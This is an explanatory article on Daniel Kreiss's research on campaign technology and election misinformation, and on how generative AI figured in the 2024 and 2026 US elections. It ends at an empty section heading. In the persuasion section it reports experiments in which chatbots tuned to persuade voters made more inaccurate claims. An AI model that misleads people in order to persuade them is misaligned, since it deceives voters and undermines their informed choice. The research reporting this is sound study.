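# Daniel Kreiss on generative AI, political campaigns and democratic elections

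## Daniel Kreiss and his research on campaign technology

Daniel Kreiss is a scholar of political communication at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). He studies how election campaigns adopt new technology and how platforms, the companies that host and rank other people's posts and ads, govern political speech. Most of his research predates the spread of generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It is still relevant because Kreiss has spent much of his career studying why some campaigns get so much more than others out of technology that is open to everybody, a question that applies to every new campaign tool.

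Public worry about AI in elections centres on deception, and the terms for it are easy to confuse. Leis (2025) defines a deepfake as an image, video or recording that someone made or altered with AI to show a person doing or saying something they did not. McKenzie (2023), in *Is That Real?*, uses the word more loosely, for any machine-learning manipulation of a voice or likeness that appears real. That would include a candidate's own authorised voice clone, so the narrower meaning is more useful here. A cheap fake misleads without AI, through real footage that someone has slowed down, cropped or falsely captioned. Misinformation is any false or misleading claim, whether or not the person spreading it believes it, and disinformation is the kind that people spread on purpose. A fake recording can therefore start as disinformation from the operative who made it and become an honest error when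 a voter who believes it shares it. Plenty of AI content in campaigns fits none of these categories. A fundraising email that a staffer drafted with ChatGPT need not mislead anyone, and *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that fabricated events and candidate interactions were rarer in the 2024 elections worldwide than researchers had expected.

### Career and posts

Kreiss earned a BA from Bates College and an MA and a PhD in communication from Stanford. He joined UNC in July 2011 and is now the Edgar Thomas Cato Distinguished Professor in its Hussman School of Journalism and Media. He is an associate editor of the journal *Political Communication* and an affiliated fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project. Besides his books on campaigns, he has written on polarization, misinformation and the rules that platforms set for political speech.

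He also co-founded UNC's Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (CITAP), a research center on digital politics. His current title there is slightly unclear. Two undated biographies, UNC Hussman's *Daniel Kreiss* and CITAP's *Daniel Kreiss*, list him as faculty director. The most recent dated page, the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *AI and the Midterm Elections*, from October 2026, lists him and a colleague, Shannon McGregor, as principal investigators. He may hold both roles, but "principal investigator" is the safer description for late 2026.

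### From Howard Dean to Barack Obama

In his Stanford dissertation, *Taking our country back?* (2010), Kreiss concluded that digital technologies "are not the primary drivers" of change in political practice. He disagreed with the many scholars who, when he began this work, explained online campaigning by cost. They argued that digital networks had made political information cheap to produce and spread, so large numbers of people could act together without a formal organisation, and poor campaigns had a better chance against rich ones. Kreiss also thought that scholars had overstated how democratic the new tools were, since they gave consultants far more power to motivate supporters and direct their work.

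Kreiss turned the dissertation into a book, *Taking Our Country Back* (2012). He interviewed over fifty people who had worked in politics, did fieldwork in both stages of the 2008 presidential race and drew on archives. He starts from an obvious gap in the cost explanation. Every candidate in 2003 had access to e-mail and blogs, but Howard Dean's staff were the first to use e-mail systematically to raise money and a blog to gather supporters. Dean, a former governor of Vermont, was running as an outsider for the Democratic presidential nomination. His staff also built an early social networking application so that supporters could find one another.

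Dean lost, but his staff were in demand. Four of them founded a consulting firm, Blue State Digital, which rebuilt the Democratic Party's technical systems after Dean became party chair and led the effort to create a national voter database. In 2008 the firm supplied the online platform for Barack Obama's campaign, and one of its founders, Joe Rospars, became Obama's new media director. This history supports the central claim of the book's introduction, which appeared separately as *Innovation, Infrastructure, and Organization in New Media Campaigning* (2012), that people and organisations make the information environment with tools they have spent years building.

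Kreiss argues that staff and software turned existing enthusiasm for Obama into money and volunteer work. More than two million people opened accounts on Obama's platform, and supporters used online calling tools to make over 30 million phone calls. The enthusiasm itself came from Obama's charisma and rhetoric, and from the chance to elect a Democrat and an African American president. "We didn't have to generate desire very often," said Michael Slaby, the campaign's chief technology officer.

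In *Organizing the 2008 Obama Online Campaign*, another excerpt from the book, Kreiss describes how campaign manager David Plouffe made new media a division of its own, which helped the campaign turn enthusiasm into resources. Rospars ranked with the heads of field, finance and communications. He could walk into Plouffe's office to argue for something, and his division could refuse requests from the communications staff. Rospars claimed e-mail and online advertising for the division. By the summer of 2007, e-mail, advertising and merchandise were already bringing in significant revenue, which the division cited when it asked for more staff. No mass e-mail went out without the division's clearance, and by the end of the campaign the list held 13 million people. Few rival campaigns had a list that large, or a specialist with the standing to protect it from overuse.

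The book is strongest as a history of how methods pass from one campaign to the next. It is weaker on how much those methods affect election results, because it follows a single line of campaigns within one party, and some of the people in it sold campaign technology for a living and had reason to think well of it. His next book makes the comparison with the other party.

### Why the parties diverged

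In 2012 Obama's re-election campaign used data and digital media in far more sophisticated ways than Mitt Romney's. The gap had lasted for two presidential elections, and the Republican Party acknowledged it in its review after 2012. This was hard to explain with existing theories. The political scientist Larry Bartels had reasoned that campaigns with similar resources mostly cancel each other out, and Bruce Bimber, a scholar of political communication, had reasoned that presidential campaigns soon match each other's innovations.

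In *Prototype Politics*, Kreiss (2016) set out to explain why. He and two graduate students, Scott Brennen and Christopher Jasinski, combined Federal Election Commission records with LinkedIn profiles and other data to trace the career of every technology, digital, data and analytics staffer they could identify on the presidential campaigns of 2004, 2008 and 2012, including the primaries. They found 629 people, one of whom had worked for both parties. Kreiss also interviewed practitioners on both sides.

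| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Technology staff, 2004–2012 | 507 | 123 |
| Firms and organisations they founded, to May 2014 | 67 | 15 |
| Technology staff on the 2012 general election campaign | 342 (Obama) | 87 (Romney) |
| Of these, mainly from technology, data or analytics jobs | 48 | 7 |
| Of these, mainly from other commercial jobs | 58 | 34 |

His explanation has two parts. The first concerns how campaigns develop new practices and draws on work by the sociologists John Padgett and Walter Powell (Powell had advised his dissertation). New practices tend to appear when people carry skills from one field into another. Carol Davidsen, for instance, came to Obama's 2012 campaign with years of experience in the cable industry and devised a system that used data from cable boxes to decide where to buy television ads. But campaigns also need people with political experience.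 Obama's campaign manager, Jim Messina, liked to cite advice from Google's chairman to hire smart people over political people, and Kreiss thinks this undervalued the veterans. Eleven staffers had gone together from the 2008 campaign to the party or its organising arm and then to the 2012 campaign, and the newcomers relied on such people's knowledge of how elections work.

The second part explains why Democrats in particular invested. Practitioners widely agree that George W. Bush's 2004 campaign had better voter data and a more advanced internet operation than John Kerry's. Democrats believed Kerry should have won, so they looked for a cause of his defeat that they could address. They settled on Dean's failed campaign as what Kreiss calls a prototype, a model that makes a new way of campaigning look possible and worth paying for. Thirteen people from Dean's campaign and the parallel efforts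 around Wesley Clark, another 2004 candidate, went on to launch 18 firms and organisations. Republicans had won and saw less reason to change. John McCain's defeat in 2008 didn't alter that view, since the economy seemed to have doomed him whatever he did. They turned to Obama's campaign as a prototype of their own only after Romney lost a race they thought winnable.

The book won a 2017 award from the American Political Science Association, according to the Social Trends Institute. The staffing data strongly support the argument that Democrats built a much larger corps of specialists, but they fit the argument about outsiders less well. Obama's 2012 team had more people from technology and commerce than Romney's (106 against 41), but they made up a smaller share of the technology staff (31% against 47%). Obama's share was larger only if one counts technology and data jobs alone (14% against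 8%).

The 2004 figures are even odder. The researchers identified 34 such staffers for Kerry and six for Bush, although Bush had the better operation. Perhaps the party or outside firms did the Republican work, or many of the people who did it had no online profile to find. Either way, a headcount is a rough measure of what a campaign can do. The account of defeats as turning points is plausible, but there are only a handful of presidential elections to test it against.

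### One tool, two campaigns

The clearest small example is Twitter, which cost the Obama and Romney campaigns the same in 2012. For *Seizing the moment* (2014), Kreiss interviewed staffers from both campaigns and analysed their posts. Romney's digital staff needed approval for each tweet, and by the end of the race 22 people had to give it, according to Scripps News' *Romney vetted tweets 22 times social media tales from 2012*. One director joked that the campaign sent "the best tweets ever written by 17 people." Obama's staff had much more freedom. When Clint Eastwood addressed an empty chair at the Republican convention, they posted a reply while people were still talking about it.

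Romney's team did well when it could prepare. A month before the first debate it began dry runs, with a 90-page research dossier and around 200 infographics, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *How political campaigns use Twitter to shape media coverage* (2014). So the staff were capable, but the chain of approval slowed them. Obama's team judged a tweet by whether reporters were talking about it, not by follower count, according to *The real story about how the Obama and Romney campaigns used Twitter* (2014), an account of the study on the political science blog The Monkey Cage.

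A program that drafts tweets quickly would have done little for Romney's staff in 2012, who could already write tweets but had to wait for permission to send them. Kreiss does not draw this inference himself, and it may be a poor guide to the effects of generative AI. The campaigns in his books needed engineers to build their tools, whereas a chatbot comes ready-made and may stand in for some of the specialists whom Republicans lacked. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, found that challengers' campaigns produced significantly more detectable AI content than incumbents' did between 2023 and 2025. This is consistent with cheap tools appealing most to less established campaigns, although producing more content does not necessarily win votes.

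### Platforms and the first writing on AI

Kreiss's most recent book on digital politics is a textbook, *Platforms, Power, and Politics* (2023), which he wrote with Ulrike Klinger of the European University Viadrina and Bruce Mutsvairo of Utrecht University. The three treat platforms as powerful in their own right, because a platform's design, rules and business model affect which political messages people see, but they add that law, history and economics also shape platforms. The book has chapters on campaigns, platform governance and misinformation, but none of its 13 chapter titles mentions AI. In a review, Zhang and Wang (2025) praised the book as an introduction but complained that concepts recur from chapter to chapter without systematic development.

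Klinger, Kreiss and Mutsvairo do discuss AI in a short essay they wrote shortly before the textbook came out. The essay appeared the same year under the same main title, *Platforms, Power, and Politics*. They class ChatGPT and image generators as technologies for producing content, and argue that their effect on society depends on the power of platforms and media to distribute that content. Their example is the AI-generated picture of the Pope in a Balenciaga coat, which could astonish people around the world only because platforms showed it to them. They note that far-right parties were already posting AI-generated images. They also object that nobody outside the companies knows what data the models were trained on, and therefore what biases they have.

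The authors grant that generative AI, together with the dismantling of content moderation at Twitter under Elon Musk, "could wreak havoc in upcoming elections," but they argue that technology alone does not harm democracy. In their view, the outcome depends on how political actors choose to use it and on the institutions that restrain them. This is close to what Kreiss concluded about e-mail and blogs in 2010, except that the essay also considers platforms. The claim is hard to test because, if the effect of AI depends on context everywhere, both a quiet election and a chaotic one are consistent with it. The essay does not estimate how large the effect should be in a given place.

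### Public statements on AI since 2023

Only two public items connect Kreiss by name with generative AI in elections, though there may well be others:

- **2023:** the essay with Klinger and Mutsvairo. It is joint work, so its views are his only as one of three authors.
- **7 October 2026:** a CITAP panel at UNC on AI and the midterm elections. The UNC Center for Media Law and Policy listed Kreiss as a panelist, along with Brennen, who had helped build the staffing data and now directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, and Rob Flaherty, a deputy campaign manager for Joe Biden's 2024 campaign. The advertised topics included AI-made campaign content, the ways voters look up candidates, and local fears about data centers. No transcript of what Kreiss said has surfaced.

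## Whether technology or political leaders drive election misinformation

Kreiss blames false beliefs about elections more on political elites than on technology. Many other people blame social media and, since 2023, generative AI. Political elites here are the office-holders, candidates, party leaders and prominent media figures whose words reach large audiences. They can gain power by dividing the public, and sometimes by lying to it. Kreiss developed this argument in work on social media, so applying it to deepfakes is mostly an inference. The 2024 election was the first good chance to see how well it applies to them.

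### The argument about platforms

In 2020 Kreiss and Shannon McGregor argued in the magazine Slate that Americans worry too much about political misinformation. Three years later they took on the related claim that platforms are tearing the country apart. In *A review and provocation*, Kreiss and McGregor (2023) review the research on polarization, the distance between groups in their policies, identities or feelings about one another. They write much less about misinformation, but they count disinformation among the tools that groups use to pursue power. Their case rests on four premises, and the later evidence on AI bears on only some of them.

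The first premise is that nobody has firmly established that platforms cause polarization. A systematic review by Kubin and Von Sikorski found that social media use generally increases polarization, but it also found inconsistent results, poor definitions and too many studies of Twitter. Other researchers found that polarization had grown most among the people who use the internet least, which counts against the view that the internet is the main cause. There is also little evidence that social media confines people to "filter bubbles" of agreeable opinion, and several studies link it to more varied information.

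Kreiss and McGregor argue that political identities form over a lifetime, through church services, talk radio, television, neighbours and much else, rather than from "discrete individual bits of content." Social media gets so much attention partly because researchers and journalists can see it, whereas almost nobody records what people hear in church. If this is right, experiments that measure the short-term effect of a few posts will miss most of what shapes people's politics, and one fake video should rarely change anyone's politics, although Kreiss and McGregor do not discuss fake videos.

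The third premise is that leaders harden social divisions because it helps them win power, an incentive that a platform cannot remove by adjusting its feed. For Kreiss and McGregor, the gravest recent example is the decision of many Republican leaders to question the 2020 election result, which culminated in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The parties also disagree about who can become a citizen, who gets government benefits and whom the law protects equally, so correcting each side's misperceptions of the other would not end their conflict.

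The last premise, that polarization can be good for democracy when it comes from a struggle for equal rights, is a value judgement and the most contentious part of the paper. Kreiss and McGregor cite survey research by Jardina and Ollerenshaw, who found that the racial attitudes of White Democrats and White Republicans had moved further apart, mainly because White Democrats had become more favourable towards Black Americans. Kreiss and McGregor think this is an improvement, though a researcher who measured only the distance between the parties would record it as a worsening. They object to any measure that does not distinguish Black Lives Matter from Stop the Steal, the campaign to overturn the 2020 election result.

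The point about measurement seems right, because measuring how much two groups dislike each other doesn't show whether either has a good reason. But somebody then has to decide which movements are democratic, and many Republicans would reject the paper's description of their party as increasingly extreme and anti-democratic. The paper is also a review and doesn't estimate how much leaders contribute compared with platforms.

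The influence of leaders is also hard to separate from that of technology. Kreiss and McGregor themselves say that platforms promote emotional and extreme content, reward politicians who are good at producing it, and help scattered White nationalists find one another. If so, platforms shape what leaders have an incentive to say. Platforms may be unable to remove the incentive to divide people, but they can strengthen or weaken it.

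Kreiss's next project gives technology more weight. In the 2024 collection *Media and January 6th*, White, Kreiss and colleagues describe the rioters as driven by "blatant lies, political anger, and racial animus." But according to the book's abstract, the contributors also think that platforms, social media and the news media played an important role in creating the conditions for the attack. The programme for the book's launch, from UNC's Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (2024), adds that scholars should study partisan media as political organisations. Kreiss therefore accepts that technology can do harm, but he objects to explanations that leave out who is using it and what they want.

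### Objections from the social media years

Some critics think that this still assigns the companies too little blame. *The Facts on Misinformation*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, grants that most causes of polarization are older than social media, but argues that Facebook and its rivals have intensified it since the 2010s. The piece responds to Manvir Singh rather than to Kreiss and McGregor, who could accept much of it. The main disagreement is about what to do. Changing platforms may be worthwhile even if they add only modestly to a serious problem, because a feed is easier to change than a party leader's ambitions.

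The extremism researcher Berger (2024) attacks the emphasis on elites more directly. Berger writes that around 232,000 Americans may have died because they were hesitant about COVID vaccines, and that much of that hesitancy came from online misinformation that did not start with political elites. This is a good counterexample to any claim that harmful falsehoods always come from elites. It is less clear how far it extends to elections because, unlike refusing a vaccine, trying to overturn a result requires the involvement of officials, lawyers and a candidate.

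Election misinformation often spreads through both social media and political leaders. In September 2024, a rumour that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets circulated on local Facebook pages. JD Vance, the Republican candidate for vice president, repeated it, and Donald Trump then did so in a televised debate with Kamala Harris. Ordinary users started the story without needing AI, and it would probably have stayed in Ohio without the politicians.

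An article in Scientific American reaches a conclusion close to Kreiss's from research on audiences. Outright fake news is rare on social media, and a small minority of extreme users see most of it. Yet many Americans believe false claims, including that the 2020 election was stolen. Obscure websites are a poor explanation for such widespread beliefs, so the article recommends holding political elites and the mainstream press to account.

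### The forecasts for 2024

Generative AI gave the technological explanation a new, more worrying form. In International Business Times UK's *Deepfakes Could Fuel 'Tsunami of Misinformation' In 2024 US Election*, Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and professor emeritus at the University of Washington, said, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation." He was "completely terrified" but hoped to be proven wrong.

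There were decent reasons for alarm. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Di Fonzo (2023), in *What You Need to Know About Generative AI's Emerging Role*, that in 2016 an influence campaign had required a building full of Russians in St Petersburg, and that hobbyists could now do the same work. Meanwhile X, Meta and YouTube were cutting back on moderation. American presidential elections can also be extremely close. Hetzner (2024) pointed out in *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn* that Joe Biden's victory in 2020 came down to 44,000 votes in three states. In a race that close, a forger might change the result by keeping a few thousand people at home in the right places, perhaps with a recording released too late for anyone to debunk.

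Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who specialises in detecting manipulated media, was more careful about the size of the threat. In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, he wrote that AI-generated misinformation would definitely affect the election but that nobody knew by how much. His examples ranged from bots pushing state propaganda to fake photographs of Trump among adoring Black voters. His prediction is hard to fault but also hard to test, because any effect at all would confirm it.

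Even in 2023 some practitioners doubted the pessimistic view. Pat Dennis, research chief at the Democratic group American Bridge, described that view to Di Fonzo as 2016 but "an order of magnitude worse", then objected that it left out voters' interest in finding out what is true. Despite the warning about hobbyists, Schneier doubted that anything could polarize the country further.

The usual example is from January 2024. Shortly before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had commissioned the recording. Phillips's campaign denied any knowledge of it, and Kramer later claimed he had done it as a warning about AI. Emory University's *Candidate AI* (2024) notes that Biden still won the primary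 easily. Some voters may have stayed home because of the call, but too few to change the result. The same call would be much more worrying in a race with a margin like those of 2020.

Before ChatGPT existed, two men had used robocalls to give Black voters false information about voting by mail, a case that Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center described to Di Fonzo. The method was therefore old, and AI added a voice that listeners trusted. Kramer was a paid campaign professional, not a hobbyist or a party leader with a large following, and so doesn't fit neatly into either account.

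Kreiss has made no known statement about the robocall or about how the deepfake forecasts turned out. His 2023 essay with Klinger and Mutsvairo was a milder warning than Etzioni's, but it was still a warning, so he was not among those who predicted that nothing would happen.

### What researchers found afterwards

The predicted surge of AI-generated election misinformation did not happen. The most concrete evidence comes from *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published in December 2024. For every case in WIRED journalists' database of AI use in that year's elections around the world, they asked what the maker had used AI for and what similar content would have cost without it.

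Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. In the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made similar content cheaply with ordinary editing or a human impersonator. They also cited the News Literacy Project, an education charity, which had found cheap fakes about seven times as often as AI-made content in its collection of 2024 election misinformation. They argue that demand is the limiting factor. People who want to believe something bad about the other side will accept crude evidence, so better forgeries add little.

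The sample contains only what journalists noticed, so it would miss a successful fake in a private group chat or one that nobody recognised as fake. The number of deepfakes also does not show how many people saw each one. Still, the Biden robocall became world news within days, and it would be odd if many equally ambitious efforts had gone unnoticed.

Other counts gave similar results. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Abundance Institute's *Part V*, which draws on about 42 weeks of data from before the US vote, found no evidence that generative AI had harmed the election process or its outcome. The institute promotes new technology, so its conclusion deserves some caution. But Jackson and Harper (2025), who take the risks seriously and list real cases of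 AI-assisted foreign interference and voter suppression, also conclude in *Promise and Peril* that many of the forecast threats did not materialise.

Simon and Altay (2025) try to explain why in *Don't Panic Yet*. They compare the predictions, one of which was of a "tech-enabled Armageddon," with the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. They argue that mass persuasion is hard, with or without AI. A message has to reach people who have many other things to look at, then change the minds of voters who mostly have firm loyalties and discount what the other side tells them. Making many more messages does little about either problem, and tailoring each one to its reader has shown smaller benefits than its promoters hoped.

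### Persuasion and power

Kreiss and McGregor agree with Simon and Altay that isolated pieces of content seldom transform anyone's politics. The two pairs' arguments otherwise differ considerably, which affects how reassuring 2024 should be.

Simon and Altay argue that AI changes few votes, and on their view an election in which deepfakes moved few people is good news. For Kreiss, such an election could still be dangerous. The leaders of the campaign to overturn the 2020 result needed Trump's existing supporters to believe that the election had been stolen, or at least to act as if they did. They did not need to use deepfakes or convert Democrats. *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, makes a related criticism of the whole field. It argues that by sorting claims into true and false, researchers and journalists came to treat persuasion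 as the main danger of misinformation. That leaves out falsehoods that give committed supporters a reason to do what they already wanted to do.

A political leader can exploit AI without using it. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph of a Detroit rally that thousands of people had attended. A count of deepfakes would miss this claim, even though it came from one of the most powerful people in the country. Leaders can also commission fakes themselves. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes a labelled AI video of the Texas Democrat James Talarico that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee ran in the 2026 midterms.

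These examples favour Kreiss's account, but it is also the harder of the two to refute. Almost any political falsehood that becomes important will eventually be repeated by some politician, who can then be called the cause. To test the account fairly, one would have to check whether belief in a claim rose before or after prominent people repeated it.

### Thin data and persuasive chatbots

One reply to the sceptics, made in an analysis from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is that the data are too thin to dismiss the threat. Platforms share little with outside researchers, private messages are mostly out of reach, and 2024 was a single election year, since when the tools have become much better. This is a sound objection to assuming that later elections will be as quiet as those of 2024. It is a weaker reason for alarm, since thin data cannot show that a hidden effect exists.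 The objection bears on the counts of deepfakes and on the premise that nobody has firmly tied technology to political harm, but not on the premise about leaders' incentives.

The stronger reply comes from chatbot experiments published in December 2025. A chatbot can answer a voter's particular objections for as long as the voter will talk, whereas a deepfake is a finished piece of content, much like an advertisement.

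In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science, Hackenburg and colleagues compared ways of making language models more persuasive. They ran three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Adapting the argument to the individual did much less, which supports Simon and Altay's doubts about personalised messages. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, or what looked like them. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

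In the Nature paper *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates rather than issues. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of video ads in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

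These results seriously weaken the view that persuasion is too hard for AI to matter. They also count somewhat against Kreiss and McGregor's premise that political attitudes build up through countless encounters, because one conversation produced a measurable change. But a change of a few points on a rating scale is far from a new political identity, and many people whose ratings change will still vote as they had planned. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters of the other party to talk to its chatbot, which is the problem of reach that Simon and Altay stress. That obstacle will shrink if people routinely ask general-purpose chatbots about candidates, because then the voter starts the conversation.

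The experiments don't contradict the premise about power, and they arguably make it more important. The same models produced arguments for Harris or for Trump depending on their instructions, so it matters a great deal who writes those instructions. Kreiss has not published this argument, but it follows naturally from his work. It would also broaden his idea of who is powerful, because the people able to instruct the most widely used chatbots work for a handful of technology companies and hold no political office. The clearest evidence against him would be an election in which a chatbot or a fake from an obscure source moved many voters against the urging of their own party's leaders. Nobody documented such a case in 2024.

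## How campaigns use generative AI

Kreiss has said almost nothing on the record about how campaigns use generative AI, and no account of his remarks at the October 2026 panel has surfaced. On a similar panel before the 2024 election, he discussed how platforms moderate political leaders, according to CITAP's *Freedom, Media, and Power* (2024). The same newsletter includes comments on AI in campaigns but doesn't attribute them to him.

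*Prototype Politics*, an older work by Kreiss, explained the technological gap between the parties by their staff and organisations rather than their access to tools. If generative AI follows that pattern, adoption should be uneven, and well-staffed firms should gain most because they can spare people to learn the tools and reorganise work around them. Campaigns are also likely to use AI for routine office work before they trust it to persuade voters, because a bad summary may waste an hour but the public won't see it. Romney's 22 approvers show how nervous a campaign can be about what the public sees. These predictions are inferences from Kreiss's work, and he has not made them himself.

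### The slow start in 2024

The 2024 campaigns had little time to learn generative AI tools. ChatGPT had come out only in November 2022, and campaigns had to work out the tools' risks and uses at the same time. Jackson and Harper interviewed 20 people between October and December 2024, half before the election and half after. The interviewees included consultants and AI vendors from both parties, as well as people in the technology industry. They said political use of generative AI was still at an early stage.

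Some of the most visible uses were closer to publicity stunts. Jackson and Harper describe three presidential candidates, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who offered voters chatbot versions of themselves. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy chatbots, though Kennedy's came back with another provider. All three candidates got plenty of press coverage but lost. *AI and the Future of American Politics* recounts that Jason Palmer relied heavily on AI avatars and beat Biden in American Samoa's very small Democratic primary.

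In Campaigns & Elections' *Why This Wasn't an AI Election for Campaigns*, Mike Nellis, a Democratic fundraiser who sells an AI e-mail tool called Quiller, gave more specific reasons for the slow start. He said many practitioners were afraid of the technology, and by the time they understood it they were too busy to change how they worked. The article adds a possible commercial reason, which is that a firm that bills clients for a copywriter's hours may lose money if the copywriter gets faster.

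Nellis rated AI's overall impact on the 2024 campaigns at two or three out of ten. This low score is more believable because Nellis has an AI product to sell. It also fits Kreiss's general view, since campaigns had access to the tools but lacked the habits and incentives to use them. But Nellis also said that some local officials could not have run an e-mail programme at all without Quiller. If many small campaigns are in that position, AI may help understaffed campaigns more than well-staffed ones.

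### What consultants say they do

Adoption has risen quickly since then. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade body, has surveyed its members twice. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025) covers 200 current and lapsed members, and its 2026 report of the same title covers 213 members who answered in March 2026. The last five rows of the table give the share of respondents who named each task among the most valuable ways AI had helped them.

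| | Spring 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work at least daily | 34% | 57% |
| Use AI for work at least weekly | 59% | 83% |
| Democrats who use it daily | 28% | 49% |
| Republicans who use it daily | 44% | 64% |
| Drafting proposals and internal materials | 32% | 38% |
| Summarising research, news or transcripts | 24% | 37% |
| Brainstorming messages or strategy | 27% | 34% |
| Writing e-mails, texts or fundraising appeals | 26% | 20% |
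| Making videos, graphics or ad copy | 12% | 16% |

The answers support the expectation that routine work comes first. Consultants valued AI most for office tasks that voters never see, and the biggest rise was in summarising. In 2025 only 6% named voter targeting. The apparent fall in the share who named writing appeals could be due to chance, because each survey has a margin of error of about seven points. The question also measures value rather than frequency, so a consultant who uses AI for every fundraising text might still have chosen another task. Most respondents own or help run consulting firms, so the surveys provide little evidence about volunteers using free chatbots on school board campaigns.

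More surprisingly, Republican consultants use AI more than Democratic ones, although Democrats had far more technology staff in Kreiss's data. Each survey included fewer than 100 consultants from each party, so a gap in one survey could be due to chance, but a gap of about 15 points appeared in both. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, predicted that a partisan gap in AI use would widen. Among these consultants, the gap had not widened by March 2026, since both parties' daily use rose by about 20 points.

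Kreiss's theory about defeats is hard to apply here. It predicts heavy Democratic investment after 2024 if Democrats thought better technology could have prevented their loss, but it isn't clear that they thought so. Attitudes to AI may matter more. In the 2026 survey, 59% of Republican consultants expected AI to have a positive effect on campaigns and consulting, compared with 27% of Democratic consultants. Democrats may be using AI less partly because they dislike it, but people may also come to like AI as they use it.

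The evidence for Kreiss's pattern is mixed on firm size. The 2025 report gives no breakdown by firm size, so the two years can't be compared. In 2026, 61% of consultants at firms with 26 or more employees said their firm paid for enterprise or custom AI tools, against 14% at firms with five or fewer. Consultants at the large firms were also more likely to have used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision (49% against 33%).

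But vendors design enterprise licences for organisations with many staff, so a two-person firm has little reason to buy one, and small firms mostly bought individual subscriptions. When AAPC asked about any advanced use, such as building AI into the daily workflow, the gap between large and small firms (60% against 53%) was too small to mean much in a survey of this size. It may grow, since 72% of consultants at the largest firms planned to use AI significantly more in the midterms than in 2024, compared with 44% at the smallest. Neither survey measured whether clients raised more money or won more votes, so the idea that well-staffed firms gain most is still largely untested.

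### What candidates publish

Gueorguieva and colleagues examined campaign material directly instead of relying on campaigns' own reports. They collected about 30,000 text samples from campaign websites, X posts and e-mails, and about 105,000 images, nearly all from X. The material came from 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025 for offices from mayor to US senator. The researchers checked the text with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and the images with GPT-5.4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model. They classed 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated.

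The figure for text is more reliable than the one for images. Independent evaluations have found that Pangram rarely labels human writing as AI, though it works best on passages of more than 100 words, and many posts on X are shorter. For images, the researchers tested their model on 340 pictures from an earlier study, half of them AI-made. The model matched the earlier labels for 78.3% of the pictures. Another 16.5% were AI images it missed, and 5.2% were other images it wrongly labeled as AI.

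Those percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all 340 pictures. In that case, the model wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 pictures that were not AI-made, or roughly 10%. The rate of false alarms must be lower for campaign images, because the model flagged only 6.1% of them. But false alarms could account for much of that 6.1%, and the model would also have missed some AI images. The image count is therefore weak evidence of how common AI pictures are.

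Detectable AI content rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures, but not between 2023 and 2024. In mayoral races, the rise came a year earlier. Some of this may reflect which places voted, since 44 states held regular legislative elections in 2024 and only two did in 2025, alongside 95 special elections. An increase is plausible given how quickly consultants adopted the same tools, but its size is uncertain.

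Candidates almost never disclosed their use of generative AI. The researchers inspected 505 flagged images by hand and found no AI labels, though some of the images were probably ordinary pictures with nothing to disclose. The campaign websites are better evidence, because hundreds of text samples from them looked AI-written and only one site acknowledged AI content.

Challengers used AI content only slightly more than incumbents. The researchers scored each campaign from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content). Incumbents scored 0.014 lower on average, or about 20% below challengers in relative terms. Funding made even less difference, with a campaign that had about $238,000 scoring only 4% higher than one that had about $20,000, after allowing for incumbency, party and type of race. Adoption is uneven, as Kreiss's work would suggest, but better-funded campaigns are barely ahead.

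*AI and the Future of American Politics* predicts that AI will make the biggest difference to people challenging incumbents in safe seats, who can use both the help and the press coverage. This is one reason challengers might lead. Campaigns with experienced writers may also edit AI drafts until no detector can recognise them, in which case the detection score partly measures how carelessly a campaign uses AI.

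Spending records again suggest that campaigns use AI for routine work. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 candidates in their sample who reported paying for AI tools. Most of the common purchases were for outreach or logistics, such as texting voters, managing fundraising calls or transcribing meetings. Only four candidates paid for tools that could generate images or graphics. However, these records omit free tools and AI that a consultant uses on a candidate's behalf.

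### The ad against Jamie Ager

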